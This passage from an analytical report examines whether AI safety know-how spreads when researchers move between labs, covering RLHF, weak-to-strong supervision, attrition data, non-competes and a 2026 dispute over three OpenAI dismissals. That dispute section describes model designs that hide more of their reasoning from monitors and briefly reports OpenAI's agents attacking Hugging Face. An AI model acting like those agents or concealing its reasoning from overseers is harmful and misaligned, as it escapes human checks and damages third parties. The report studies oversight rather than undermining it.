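Nobody has yet run a comparison like that, but several well-known safety researchers have changed labs, and their publications show some of what they did before and after. A change of job doesn't establish that knowledge was transferred, because a researcher can move and then spend two years on something unrelated. Accounts of the industry often treat the two as the same. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), for example, traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, partly through people who used to work there. Its network diagram connects people and organisations by jobs, research collaborations and investments.

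A stricter test asks whether four things are true:

1. The source used the method before the move.
2. The host used it after the move, and had not used it before.
3. The mover worked on it in both places.
4. Publications alone do not explain how the host got it.

Dated papers with named authors can often show where and when a method was used and who worked on it. Whether the receiving lab could have learned the method just by reading about it is usually a matter of judgement, because it requires guessing what would have happened without the move.

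A recruit could improve a lab's daily habits without leaving any sign in a paper, so a move that fails the test may still have carried know-how. Passing the test may show only that the recruit kept using the method. Singh and Agrawal found that almost half of the effect of hiring inventors came from recruits building on their own work.

### The founders of Anthropic

A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they worried that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards (Nolan, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, 2025). RLHF is the easiest method to trace from OpenAI to Anthropic.

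Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of Anthropic's future founders, co-wrote OpenAI's 2017 paper with DeepMind on training simulated figures from human preferences. Both also worked on OpenAI's first paper applying the method to language models, in 2019, and Amodei worked on the Reddit summariser that followed in 2020. In April 2022 both men co-wrote Anthropic's paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant with Amanda Askell and others. Askell had also co-written OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which was published a month earlier. According to a note in the InstructGPT paper, she did that work at OpenAI before leaving for Anthropic.

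The documents therefore show the same people using the same method at both companies. Anthropic did not exist before the move, so it cannot have used the method earlier. This makes the test easier to pass than it would be for an established lab, and it also means the newcomers had no existing staff to teach.

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's RLHF know-how came with its founders from OpenAI, because OpenAI had released the summariser's paper and code before Anthropic started, and Huang and colleagues later got good results from them. Meta, which did not grow out of OpenAI, described extensive use of RLHF in its July 2023 Llama 2 paper, fifteen months after Anthropic's paper. Anthropic would probably have adopted RLHF eventually without anyone from OpenAI. Its founders may have saved it much of those fifteen months, though Meta may have been less interested at first.

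It is hard to tell whether a practice reached a lab through its researchers' experience or through published papers. The 2019 OpenAI paper reported that updating a model continuously as human judgements came in made the software complicated and the quality of the judgements hard to check, so it recommended collecting them in batches. Anthropic's 2022 paper describes a compromise of this kind, with fresh human feedback and updated models roughly every week. Amodei and Brown may have learned this lesson at OpenAI and applied it at Anthropic, but the recommendation was in print, and any careful reader could have followed it.

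We can therefore only infer what the founders knew beyond the papers, though the inference is fairly safe. They had watched early versions fail and managed the people who compared answers. OpenAI kept the method after they left and used it to build ChatGPT. The founders also brought skill in training large models (Brown was the first author of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper), so critics who say safety researchers speed up AI can cite the same move.

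### Jan Leike and the supervision of stronger models

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. The AI news site Data Phoenix reported that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. Scalable oversight means helping people check AI work that they could not judge unaided, and automated alignment research means having AI systems do some of the safety research.

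*Weak-to-strong generalisation* is the easiest of these to trace. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. In December 2023 Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and ten colleagues at OpenAI studied a stand-in for this problem, with a weak model in the role of the human supervisor. They trained a strong model on the weak one's answers, mistakes included, and then measured how much of the gap in ability the strong model recovered:

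$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak answers} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a test and the strong one would score 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model scores 80% after training on the weak model's answers instead, it has recovered two thirds of the gap. The OpenAI team got its better results by encouraging the strong model to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the weak model's. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way on answers from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance.

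Leike and Kirchner continued this research at Anthropic. In April 2026 they published *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* on the company's alignment blog with Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and Joe Benton, according to the reference list of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The title combines two of the three topics Leike had announced two years earlier. Wen and Leike had also worked on a 2025 method for training a model on labels it produces itself, for tasks where people cannot supply reliable ones.

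Three of the five people who wrote the 2026 work had not co-written the OpenAI paper. This is modest evidence that the research spread beyond the people who brought it, and most such cases offer less. Benton left for METR that summer, so some of the skill may have reached a third organisation, though METR may not have a use for it.

Scalable oversight doesn't count as know-how that Jan Leike brought to Anthropic, because Anthropic was already working on it. In 2022, Samuel Bowman, Amanda Askell and others there published a paper on measuring progress in scalable oversight. Data Phoenix reported that Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers were expected to report to Leike as his team took shape. He may have learned as much from them as they did from him.

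Publication also weakens the case that hiring spread weak-to-strong generalisation. OpenAI published its paper, and many other researchers took up the question. By the summer of 2026 they were combining it with newer training techniques, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), both of which cite theoretical studies of when the effect should occur. Hiring from OpenAI can hardly explain all of this. Anthropic's staff could have read the paper too, but without Leike they might not have chosen to spend years on it. His clearest contribution may have been an agenda and the authority to pursue it, rather than a technique that nobody else could learn.

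The breakup of OpenAI's Superalignment team is also close to a natural experiment in which a lab shuts a whole safety team, though not a clean one, because the team's leaders had already resigned. It lowers the estimate of how much OpenAI lost specifically because Leike moved to Anthropic. Once he had resigned and the team was gone, OpenAI would have lost most of that work even if he had retired.

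John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had led the work on PPO, the algorithm that adjusts the model in the summariser project. He left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to alignment research and that his decision was personal (Fortune, 2025). By February 2025 he was leaving for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Six months is enough time to give colleagues a great deal of advice but short for a research project, so the lack of a clear trail in publications would be weak evidence that he passed on little.

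### Andrea Vallone and distressed users

Andrea Vallone's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026 involves a different kind of skill. In three years at OpenAI, she founded the Model Policy research team and worked on GPT-4 and GPT-5. In her last year there, she led research on how a model should respond when a user shows signs of emotional dependency or mental distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. The question had become urgent because some users, including teenagers, had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and several families had sued.

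Vallone described it as a question with "almost no established precedents", as Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. She had also helped to develop *rule-based rewards*, a way of turning a written policy into a training signal. Developers first break the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "the answer acknowledges the user's feelings" or "the answer is judgemental". A second model then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The total reward is

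$$R = R_{\text{pref}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual reward-model score, $\phi_i$ is the estimated probability that statement $i$ is true of the answer, and $w_i$ is its weight, which is negative for faults. In the version that OpenAI published in 2024, a request for help with self-harm called for a refusal with an empathetic apology, while some other dangerous requests called for a brief, plain one.

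Anyone can copy that formula, but deciding which statements belong in the sum is harder. If a lonely user talks to a chatbot every night, for example, giving out a helpline number in the first reply could feel like a rejection, but hours of warm conversation could deepen the dependency. Someone who has read many such conversations, and argued about them with clinicians and engineers, probably has a better sense of where a written rule will go wrong. This judgement is a good candidate for tacit knowledge.

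Vallone's work at OpenAI and her appointment to Anthropic's alignment team are documented, but news reports from the week of a hire cannot show what the new employer learned from it. In December 2025, the month before she joined, Anthropic described the measures it already had for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including a classifier to detect them and links to crisis services. OpenAI had published an account of its work on the same problem that October. If Claude later handled distressed users better, Vallone's arrival would be one of several possible explanations.

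Anthropic adopting a method that OpenAI had never published would be stronger evidence that know-how had moved. For example, Anthropic's testers might start checking how a model's answers drift over a week of conversations with the same user, using a scoring guide that closely resembled one Vallone had used at OpenAI. Only people inside both companies could confirm the resemblance, and OpenAI might object to the reuse.

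She also reports to Leike, whose time at OpenAI overlapped with hers. If Tandon and colleagues' finding about prior ties applies here, Anthropic may learn less from her than from a stranger, though having worked at the same company is a weaker tie than a shared patent.

### The departures of 2026

Most of the moves that made headlines in 2026 involved people who train models or build products.

| Who moved | From and to | When | Known mainly for |
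|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI to Anthropic | January | Safety |
| Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz | Thinking Machines to OpenAI | January | Training and products |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic to OpenAI | February | Safety |
| Noam Shazeer | Google DeepMind to OpenAI | June | Training |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | June | AI for science |
| Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel | Google DeepMind to Anthropic | June | AI for science, coding and training |

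Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz all worked at OpenAI before helping to start Thinking Machines. OpenAI rehired them as a unit, with Metz and Schoenholz reporting to Zoph, according to Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (2026). Lia Guy, another Thinking Machines researcher, was reportedly going to OpenAI too. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were about money more than anything else. Limited computing power and an unclear product plan may also have contributed.

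The evidence from star analysts suggests that this group kept most of its skill, since its members moved together to a stronger, familiar company. It is less clear what they added. Thinking Machines had released Tinker, a tool for fine-tuning open models, and some research on training methods, so they may have brought back new ideas about training. But Zoph reported to OpenAI's head of product, not its head of research. According to Axios, he was leaving OpenAI again by June, so a lab may have only a few months to learn from a team leader it hires.

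At Google DeepMind, Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures within days of each other. Shazeer had co-led work on the Gemini models and co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Adler and Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, followed him to Anthropic. By then Adler was working on coding tools for Gemini and Pritzel on training, according to Bloomberg, as summarised in The Insider's *Из Google в Anthropic переходят еще два ключевых исследователя ИИ*. Bloomberg's sources expected a non-compete agreement to keep Jumper from starting before 2027, so months can pass between the announcement of a move and any transfer of know-how.

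In August Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found the start-up Discovery Loop, as Nolan reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Nobody in this wave of departures was known for safety work. They may have learned a lot of safety know-how while building Gemini, but no public record shows them taking a safety method to a new lab. The wave is better evidence of how skill in training models spreads.

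Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026) reports that Dylan Scandinaro left a safety job at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, the person responsible for assessing severe risks from its models. He could have brought an understanding of how Anthropic judges whether a model is too dangerous to release. But Anthropic publishes much of its reasoning about this, and his title at OpenAI does not show which parts of it he used.

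Even moves by senior staff can have little to do with research skill. IT之家 reported in *谷歌 DeepMind 核心高管再出走，首席战略官跳槽 Anthropic* that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjit Sekhon, joined Anthropic in November after about eight months in the role. He is a statistician and planned to work on grounding Claude's knowledge in reliable facts, so he may have much to offer Anthropic, but eight months of running strategy is a poor guide to how much he had learned about training Gemini.

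### How many people move

There is no audited count of moves between labs. The available figures come from companies that analyse online profiles and other public information, and these companies define workers and moves differently.

Nolan's 2025 article relied on SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers partly to help the companies it funds with recruiting. Her 2026 article relied on Zeki Data, a British data company. The table combines their figures.

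| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year retention (SignalFire, 2025) | 80% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| Recruits per departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 5.7 in 2025 | 3 in 2025 |

The retention figures cover employees in general, and publications have described them differently. Nolan called Anthropic's 80% a rate for employees hired over the last two years. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) described it as the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still there at the end of their second year. The second version makes more sense, because someone hired last month has had little time to leave. It also means the figure covers people who joined Anthropic by about the middle of 2023, when the company was far smaller. SignalFire (2026) published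 a new report that June without updated retention rates for each lab.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. It is unclear whether these ratios compare numbers of people or individual chances of leaving. If 80 of a lab's 4,000 engineers join a rival with 1,000 engineers, and 10 come the other way, the ratio of people is eight to one, but an engineer at the first lab is only twice as likely to switch. In June 2026, more than a year after SignalFire published the DeepMind ratio, The Insider's summary of Bloomberg's coverage still presented it as if it described the current wave.

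Zeki followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and warned that public information may undercount them. It found that 25% of those who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and the rest elsewhere.

Its figures for recruits per departure partly reflect growth. A company that loses a tenth of its staff in a year hires eleven people for every one who leaves if it doubles in size, but only two if it grows by a tenth. Zeki estimated annual growth in these jobs at 152% for Anthropic and 27% for DeepMind, so some of the gap between their ratios would exist even if their researchers were equally likely to leave.

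If DeepMind hired about two people for every one who left, it gained more specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images than it lost, although it may have lost its best ones. Zeki found that these specialists made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers but only 15.6% of its recruits, which Nolan described as a net loss. At that hiring rate, however, DeepMind gained about 31 of them and lost about 19 for every 100 people who left.

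Automatic summaries are even less reliable. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way*, a report compiled by software, lists 14 moves between January 2025 and August 2026 and is explicitly not a census. It reports that six researchers left Thinking Machines for four labs and that four of the six joined OpenAI, which leaves only two people for the other three labs. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) listed Dean among the researchers joining Anthropic, a day after Nolan reported that Dean was founding a start-up.

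Most recruits don't come from a rival frontier lab. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, ranked the employers the labs hire from most. Google, including DeepMind, came first for Anthropic, followed by Meta, the payments company Stripe, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI was not near the top. SignalFire's ratio for moves from OpenAI is lopsided, but such a ratio can result from a fairly small number of moves.

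None of these figures covers safety staff separately. Zeki also excludes managers, so it could miss someone like Leike, who may influence a lab largely by choosing what a team works on. Probably only a small number of safety staff move between labs. If Glass.ai's estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at four leading labs is roughly right, a dozen moves in a year would be about 3% of them. With so few moves, someone could trace each one by name, ask both labs and the mover what changed afterwards, and learn more than another analysis of 20,900 profiles is likely to show.

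## Pay, contracts and trade secrets as limits on what a mover carries

A researcher who expects to learn something valuable in a job may accept lower pay at first. The employer then gets some of its money back before the researcher leaves, and only the remainder is a knowledge spillover in the strict sense. Arrow, by contrast, thought of the knowledge that leaves with employees as a leak in the old employer's property rights. Even a full record of who moved and what they took would not show whether anybody had paid for that knowledge. A lab would have no financial reason to do less research because of departures if lower early pay covered the whole loss, but it would have good reason to hold people back with contracts and lawsuits if lower pay covered very little.

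### Lower pay first, higher pay later

The table covers men with a technical education who worked full time in Norway's machinery and equipment industry between 1986 and 1995. It shows how much more or less they earned at firms where research took up more than a fifth of all working time than men with similar schooling and experience earned at firms where it took up less than a twentieth.

| | Start of career | After more than 35 years |
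|---|---|---|
| Scientists and engineers | −6.1% | +6.8% |
| Staff with secondary technical education | −5.5% | +8.6% |

If accepting lower pay early in their careers was an investment, scientists and engineers earned about 3.6% a year on it and other technical staff earned 5.7%. These returns are plausible, so staff seem to pay for some of the knowledge they later take elsewhere.

The true pay discount may be larger than 6%. Able people tend to choose research-heavy firms and would probably have earned more than average anywhere, which hides part of the discount but also exaggerates the later premium. If young scientists and engineers accept lower pay in exchange for learning more, those who moved to a more research-heavy firm should have taken a pay cut. Instead, their pay tended to grow faster, possibly because people usually change jobs for better pay.

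The discounts added up to only about 2.6% of what the industry spent on research. That may have been a fair price, since staff only need to pay for what they could use at another firm. But firms had to recover nearly all their research spending in some other way.

The best-known AI researchers seem unlikely to accept lower pay in exchange for what they learn. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A bonus like that pays the mover for know-how, and the old employer gets none of it. The Norwegian pattern is more plausible for a new graduate who joins a lab for less than a trading firm would pay. Some of that pay gap may instead reflect a wish to do the work, and nobody seems to have published wage records that would separate the two motives.

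### What the next employer leaves unpaid

A researcher will accept lower pay now only in return for higher pay later. If the next employer pays less than the researcher's knowledge is worth, the old employer can't recover the knowledge's full value in advance through lower pay. Balsvik (2009), in *Is labor mobility a channel for spillovers from multinationals?*, tried to measure the gap between what such knowledge is worth and what the next employer pays for it. She followed workers who left multinational companies for plants whose owners operated only in Norway. About 14,400 manufacturing workers made such a move between 1990 and 2000. In 2000, 2.7% of workers in these local plants had recent experience at a multinational, but 28% of the plants employed at least one such worker.

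Her method treats a worker from a multinational as worth $1+\delta$ ordinary workers. If such workers are a share $s$ of the plant's labour $L$, the plant has the equivalent of

$$L^* = L(1 + \delta s)$$

ordinary workers. She then estimated how much the plant's output rose with $s$ when its machinery, materials and hours of work stayed the same. The newcomers contributed a little over a quarter more than long-standing colleagues. New recruits often bring energy or fresh ideas wherever they come from, so she also compared them with recruits from other local firms, and the difference was about 20%. The premium over long-standing colleagues was still 21% after she adjusted for differences in ability that showed up in workers' wages over time.

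Workers who had spent at least three years at a multinational earned about 5% more than comparable long-serving colleagues at the plant they moved to. If their extra work was worth 20%, the plant kept roughly three quarters of the benefit. A worker who foresaw the move would have accepted lower pay at the multinational, but only by up to the equivalent of that 5%, so nobody had paid the multinational for the rest.

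This ratio is rough for several reasons. The 20% difference between the two kinds of recruit is only marginally significant, and it comes mainly from the machinery sector. The pay figure covers people with at least three years at a multinational, while the productivity figure covers everyone with recent experience at one. When Balsvik divided workers by education, she found a clear effect only for those with less than 12 years of schooling. Her estimate for workers with more schooling, who include nearly all AI researchers, was close to zero but so imprecise that it could hide a large effect. Taken with the wage records, her results suggest that wages in Norwegian industry reflected some of the value of the know-how that moved but left out a good deal of it. They give no useful figure for AI labs.

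### When a firm should let a scientist go

Pakes and Nitzan (1982), in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel*, asked what a firm should do if it knows that a scientist could take a project's results to a rival. Their model has two periods, and everyone in it cares only about money. In the first period, the scientist works on the project for a fixed wage. In the second, once both sides know the project's results, the scientist can stay and collect a bonus set out in the contract, join or start a rival, or return to an ordinary job.

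Suppose the move would give the scientist $g$ on top of an ordinary wage and cost the firm $d$ in profit. Under the best contract, the scientist leaves only if

$$g > d \quad \text{and} \quad g > 0$$

If $g$ is smaller than $d$, the firm can offer a bonus between the two, and both sides will be better off than if the scientist left. If $g$ is larger, the firm would have to pay more to keep the scientist than it would lose by letting them go.

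In two invented cases, a lab earns 100 if its researcher stays. If the researcher leaves, the new lab gives the researcher everything it gains from the move as extra pay.

| | Capability secret | Safety method |
|---|---|---|
| Old lab's profit after the move | 55 | 98 |
| New lab's gain from the move | 35 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 108 |
| Old lab's loss, $d$ | 45 | 2 |
| Researcher's gain, $g$ | 35 | 10 |

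The capability secret earns less in total when two labs have it, because they build competing models and cut their prices, which passes part of the profit to customers. The old lab would lose 45 if the researcher took the secret elsewhere, where the researcher could get 35, so it can offer a bonus of 40 to prevent the move. The safety method hardly affects the old lab's sales but saves the new lab a lot of trouble. The old lab should let the researcher go in this case, because it would have to pay at least 10 to avoid losing 2.

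The lab can recover the bonus through lower starting pay. Suppose an ordinary wage is 20 per period, and the project has a one-in-five chance of producing the capability secret. A bonus of 40 is worth 8 on average, so the researcher would accept 12 in the first period. The lab then spends no more on average than it would on somebody who could never leave. In the safety case, a one-in-five chance of gaining 10 is worth 2, so the researcher would accept 18. The lab saves 2 in wages and expects to lose 0.4 from the departure, which leaves it 1.6 better off than if its researchers could never leave. This is why Pakes and Nitzan conclude that firms should sometimes welcome an easy exit for their scientists.

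Starting pay can fall only so far, however. If the project were certain to produce the capability secret, the researcher would have to pay the lab 20 to work there. When custom or minimum-wage law rules this out, the firm in the model still keeps its scientist but makes less profit.

In the model, stock options are the recommended form of pay because they are worth most when a project has succeeded, which is when the scientist has most to take to a rival. Equity can also affect what people say after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported. Later that spring, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce terms that made them choose between equity and criticising the company.

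The capability example depends on there being only two labs. If the new lab could also win customers from Google or Meta, its gain might be 60 instead of 35, and the old lab would agree to the researcher leaving. Pakes and Nitzan think competition from third parties is one reason scientists so often left semiconductor firms to start rivals. The safety example could also have the opposite result. If businesses choose a model because it is unusually hard to misuse, the lab that made it could lose much more than 2 when a rival learns its method.

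Frontier labs also employ many people who know the same secret. If ten researchers could each gain 35 by being the one who leaves, the lab would have to promise them over 350 in total out of a profit of 100. Pakes and Nitzan argue in a footnote that the solution still works with several scientists if starting wages can fall far enough. A lab that attracts staff with very large initial offers can't cut starting pay that far, so it may save money by letting fewer people know the secret.

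### One person with both kinds of knowledge

These examples suggest that pay will keep capability secrets where they are and let safety methods spread, unless the same researcher knows both, as is often the case among people who train models. If the two effects simply add up, the old lab loses 47 from such a researcher's move and the researcher gains 45, so the lab should pay the researcher to stay. The safety method then stays too, although the lab would have let the researcher leave if they had known only that method.

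The result reverses if the safety method is worth slightly more to the new lab, say 13 instead of 10. The researcher would then gain 48 by leaving, more than the old lab would lose. The researcher would leave and take the capability secret along, because neither side can decide about the two pieces of knowledge separately.

The nearest case in Pakes and Nitzan is the *spin-off*, a discovery that has little to do with the project's original aim. A chemist looking for one product might find another that a separate company could develop better. The chemist leaves if the extra revenue from developing it separately exceeds the cost of setting up that company. In their version, any profit the firm loses on the original invention goes in full to the chemist. In the example here, sharing the capability secret also reduces the combined profit by 10, so the safety method has to be worth more to justify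 a move.

Labs could try to separate safety know-how from trade secrets by agreement. The new lab might promise to keep the researcher away from model training for a year. If the old lab believed this, the move would look much more like one that carries only safety know-how. But the researcher can't forget the secrets, and a casual remark that one approach is a waste of time could reveal one without the old lab easily finding out.

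The model also counts only the money that goes to the firm and the scientist. In the case where the researcher knows both, a move would cost the two of them a combined 2. If the safety method would also spare the public harm worth 30, the move might well be good for society, but neither side gains by taking that into account. They would also ignore any harm to the public from faster progress in capabilities. The most profitable arrangement for a lab and its staff may therefore spread too little safety know-how, too much capability know-how, or both.

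### Clauses that delay a move

A non-compete clause makes leaving less attractive, so an employer can keep people for less money. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses in employment contracts since 1872. People who sell a business are among the few exceptions. Since 2024 the state's law has also covered clauses that employees signed in other states, and has let employees sue employers who try to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore can't use a non-compete to stop staff in California from leaving one for the other.

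Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind researchers in London had six-month noncompete clauses, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year, during which the company kept paying them. Bloomberg's sources expected a delay before John Jumper could start at Anthropic, which would be consistent with such terms.

Under British common law, a non-compete clause is void unless the employer can show that it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. A year may be reasonable for someone who knows the plans for the next Gemini model but not for a junior colleague. The Conservative government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but did not pass it into law. In November 2025 the Labour government asked for views on several options, including a limit on length and a complete ban.

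The best evidence on the effects of noncompete clauses comes from Michigan, which had banned them for decades but repealed the ban, apparently by mistake, when it reformed its competition law in 1985. The change let employers enforce the clauses, and it was unrelated to any plan to hire or retain inventors. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare Michigan's inventors with those in states that continued to refuse enforcement. They reported in 2009 that movement between employers in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states, and fell further among inventors who specialised in narrow fields and those whose skills were closely tied to one firm.

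Many safety researchers fit that description, so a non-compete may hold them back more than the average inventor. But the Michigan result shows how often inventors changed employers, not how much know-how failed to spread. Marx and Fleming later found, with Jasjit Singh, that the change also led inventors to move to states that did not enforce non-competes, so some may have avoided the clauses that way.

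Non-competes can also affect how hard people work before they leave. *Trade secret laws, labor mobility, and innovations* (Motta and Rønde, 2002), a theoretical paper, distinguishes between projects that depend mostly on the researcher and those that depend mostly on the firm's investment. A researcher who is free to leave can insist on a reward for success, which gives them a reason to work harder. When the researcher's contribution is crucial, a non-compete removes that reason and lowers the firm's profit. When the firm's spending matters most, the clause is worthwhile because it protects the investment. By this reasoning, a lab has a better case for restricting people who know the results of a very expensive training run than for restricting a theorist.

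A year-long non-compete probably reduces the value of some kinds of know-how more than others. A rival may rediscover or improve on a training recipe within that year, so the recipe is worth less by the time the researcher can use it. Having learned to distrust a high reward score should stay useful for longer. A non-compete might therefore protect capability secrets while only postponing the spread of safety know-how, but it would also keep a skilled safety researcher out of work for that year.

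### What a departing researcher may take

Even where a lab can't stop someone from taking another job, it can sue over trade secrets. To win, it must have made a reasonable effort to keep the information confidential. The law doesn't give an employer ownership of an employee's general skill, so a researcher who has learned to read a model's output before trusting its scores can do so anywhere. But a researcher who copies a lab's spreadsheet of failed training settings risks a lawsuit, and memorising it isn't necessarily safe either.

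Knowledge of what failed can count as a trade secret in American law, since it saves a competitor time and money. But it is hard to prove that a researcher skipped an experiment because a former employer had tried it. Under the 2016 federal trade-secret statute, courts also cannot stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know. California's courts refuse to assume that a new recruit will inevitably reveal the old employer's secrets.

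Recent lawsuits by AI companies have focused on files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of copying confidential material about its Grok models. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI staff to obtain source code and information about how xAI built data centres so quickly. OpenAI denied this. That September the data company Scale AI sued a rival, Mercor, claiming that a former Scale employee had taken documents about Scale's customers.

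In February 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the former employees to take secrets or that they used any at OpenAI. On this reasoning, a lab does not become liable just by hiring people who took files from a competitor. Its liability depends on its own conduct, so it has good reason to tell recruits to bring nothing with them.

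None of these suits centred on a safety method. Labs publish a lot of their safety research, and published information is no longer secret. Suing a competitor for making its models safer would also look bad. The main legal danger for a safety researcher probably comes from what they know about capabilities, or from a dispute over whether a piece of information concerns safety or capabilities.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

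Such a dispute can arise without anyone changing jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The dispute was largely over their contact with outside safety researchers.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. That summer, staff at several companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes two proposals that companies should avoid such designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted one, and Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar one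 inside OpenAI. Balesni said that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal and that he then showed Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt, whom METR had brought in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff suspected three researchers of telling Greenblatt about the company's model designs, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

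OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It also said its investigation had uncovered more than the researchers described in their public letter. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

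All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In their letter, the researchers maintain that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

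Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI's public statements did not identify the information the three had supposedly mishandled, so outsiders could not tell whether they had broken a clear rule. The omission doesn't prove the stated reason was a pretext, because a company may be unable to describe a leaked secret without revealing more of it. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations about monitoring and outside assessors, but a company can agree with its critics and still punish them for pressing their case.

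In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The 2026 dispute was especially hard to settle because its subject was both a safety question and a capability secret. The ability to monitor a model's reasoning is important for safety, but it depends partly on the model's architecture, which labs guard closely. Anthropic's agreement with METR also excludes architectures from what its staff should share. Such a rule protects the secret but makes it harder for outsiders to assess the change that worried Balesni and his colleagues.

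Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody seems to have measured whether such conversations have become rarer. If they have, the loss could be considerable, since the physicists Collins studied learned most of their technique through visits and calls. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Employees would then know in advance what they could discuss without risking their jobs.

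## Safety institutes and embedded evaluators as destinations for lab know-how

An outside body that wants a frontier lab's know-how can hire the lab's former employees or place its own staff inside the lab for a while. Governments have mostly hired. In autumn 2026, four research organisations agreed to place staff in labs, and one of them, METR, will work inside two rival labs. Former employees bring years of practice and may use most of it anywhere, though some of it slowly goes out of date. Embedded staff can see the lab's current work, but an agreement limits what they may share outside the lab.

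### How Britain staffed its institute

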